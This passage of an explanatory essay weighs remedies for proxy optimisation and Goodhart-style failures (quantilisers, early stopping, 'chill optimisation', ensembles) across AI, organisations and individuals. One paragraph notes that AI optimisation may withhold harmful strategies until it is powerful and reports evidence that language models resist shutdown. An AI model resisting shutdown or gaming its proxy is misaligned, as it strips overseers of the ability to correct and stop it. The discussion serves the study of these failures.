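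Checking the options a search actually picks may be more useful than collecting more of the original data. The training loop in *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality* raised the policy's real win rate with new data from its own matches, whereas Aouad and colleagues' formula implies that even a huge number of extra ordinary comparisons would help a language model only modestly. These results are consistent with the idea, but the two studies differ in too many ways for a direct comparison.

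### Stopping when things get worse

Neth suggests *chill optimisation*, which means starting with the best available proxy, stopping if things get worse overall, and then looking for a better proxy. This requires knowing whether the goal is rising or falling, but not measuring it exactly. The method may never reach the best outcome, and it could leave things slightly worse than at the start if the first step does harm, but it prevents a long decline.

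It depends on people noticing the decline in time. Suppose a policy adds 1 unit of value a month for six months and then removes 2 a month. A manager whose figures are four months old will first see a fall in month 11, when the total is already 4 units lower than before the policy began. She must also work out whether the fall was caused by the policy or by something else, such as a recession or a flood. Even if she is sure the policy caused it, she may have legal or institutional reasons to continue.

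Some failures also give no early warning. *Embedded Agency* notes that people who plan to exploit a measure have reason to wait until testing is over, and that an AI system's optimisation may not produce harmful strategies until it is powerful enough. For AI, chill optimisation also requires a system that lets people switch it off. Neth mentions some evidence that current language models resist shutdown, though it is unclear how much of this is role-play. He still thinks this problem is easier to solve than building the right proxy for every situation.

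### The missing knowledge

Neth's general objection is that people use a proxy because they lack certain knowledge, and these remedies tend to require that same knowledge. The objection is more serious for some remedies than for others.

| Remedy | What someone has to know | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Quantiliser | Disasters are rare in the trusted set | Can't choose options outside the set |
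| Early stopping | How far the proxy could be from the goal | Lost 10% to 44% of reward in simulations |
| Baseline penalty | The baseline is acceptable and errors aren't too heavy-tailed | Limits new behaviour |
| Chill optimisation | Whether things are getting better or worse | May notice harm too late |
| Ensemble | The models don't share their worst errors | Several models to train and run |
| Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's revised proxy | What every feature is worth now | Constant measurement of everything |

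The objection is nearly decisive against the last remedy. It is much weaker against quantilisers, because people can know that ordinary behaviour seldom ends in disaster even if they can't define what makes it good. Doctors, for example, don't need a theory of health to know that their usual treatments rarely kill patients.

Optimising less therefore has an advantage when the goal is hard to define but past behaviour is a good guide. Staying close to the usual options protects very little if those options are bad. A hospital with a high death rate, for example, needs to find out what is going wrong, and a better measure may be the only way to do that.

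### Remedies for organisations and people

Manheim describes ways for managers to use both approaches. An organisation can optimise less by paying a bonus to everyone who reaches a set standard, instead of rewarding the highest score. Salespeople then have less reason to steal credit from colleagues or pester customers, but they may relax once they reach the standard. A limit can also become a target. When regulators capped the hours airline crews could work, airlines began scheduling crews as close to the cap as possible, so some crews may now work longer than before.

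Measuring more of what matters can also help. If reading and arithmetic each count for half of a school's score, everything else counts for nothing. Adding even a crude measure, such as hours of art lessons, gives the school a reason not to cut art completely. But extra measures, like an ensemble, fail if they share a weakness. Testing more subjects doesn't stop cheating, for example, and it takes up more lesson time.

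Managers can also wait until the end of the year to decide how to weight each measure, and ignore any that staff have obviously gamed. Choosing the weights at random makes gaming less rewarding too. Manheim warns that staff may see both methods as unfair, and that delayed feedback is less effective at motivating them. Perceived unfairness isn't a problem when training an AI system, so random weights are easier to use there than in deciding people's pay.

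Chill optimisation probably carries over best to individuals. A runner can't calculate the angle between her race times and a good life, but she can often tell that she is getting more tired and seeing less of her friends. The early-stopping rule also suggests that if she has to give up more and more for each second she saves, she has probably used up the easy improvements and started to trade away other things. She might just be getting close to her physical limits, so this is a reason to look at the rest of her life rather than to stop running.

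### Evidence that would favour one approach

A fair experiment would give two teams the same flawed proxy and the same budget. One team would spend its budget on improving the proxy and then optimise it fully. The other would keep the original proxy and spend its budget on finding a good stopping point or a trusted set. The researchers would score both teams by a measure that neither had seen, and repeat the comparison under increasing optimisation pressure.

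Improving the model would be the better choice if each improvement to the proxy raised the peak and delayed the decline, and later searches found fewer serious errors. Gao and colleagues' results give this some support, since larger reward models and more data led to higher true scores. If stronger searches kept finding new errors that were just as harmful, optimising less would look better. The researchers should also record how much the cautious team loses when the proxy turns out to be sound. A 10% loss might be acceptable to avoid a rare disaster, but a 44% loss would be hard to justify for a chatbot whose worst mistake is a long-winded answer.
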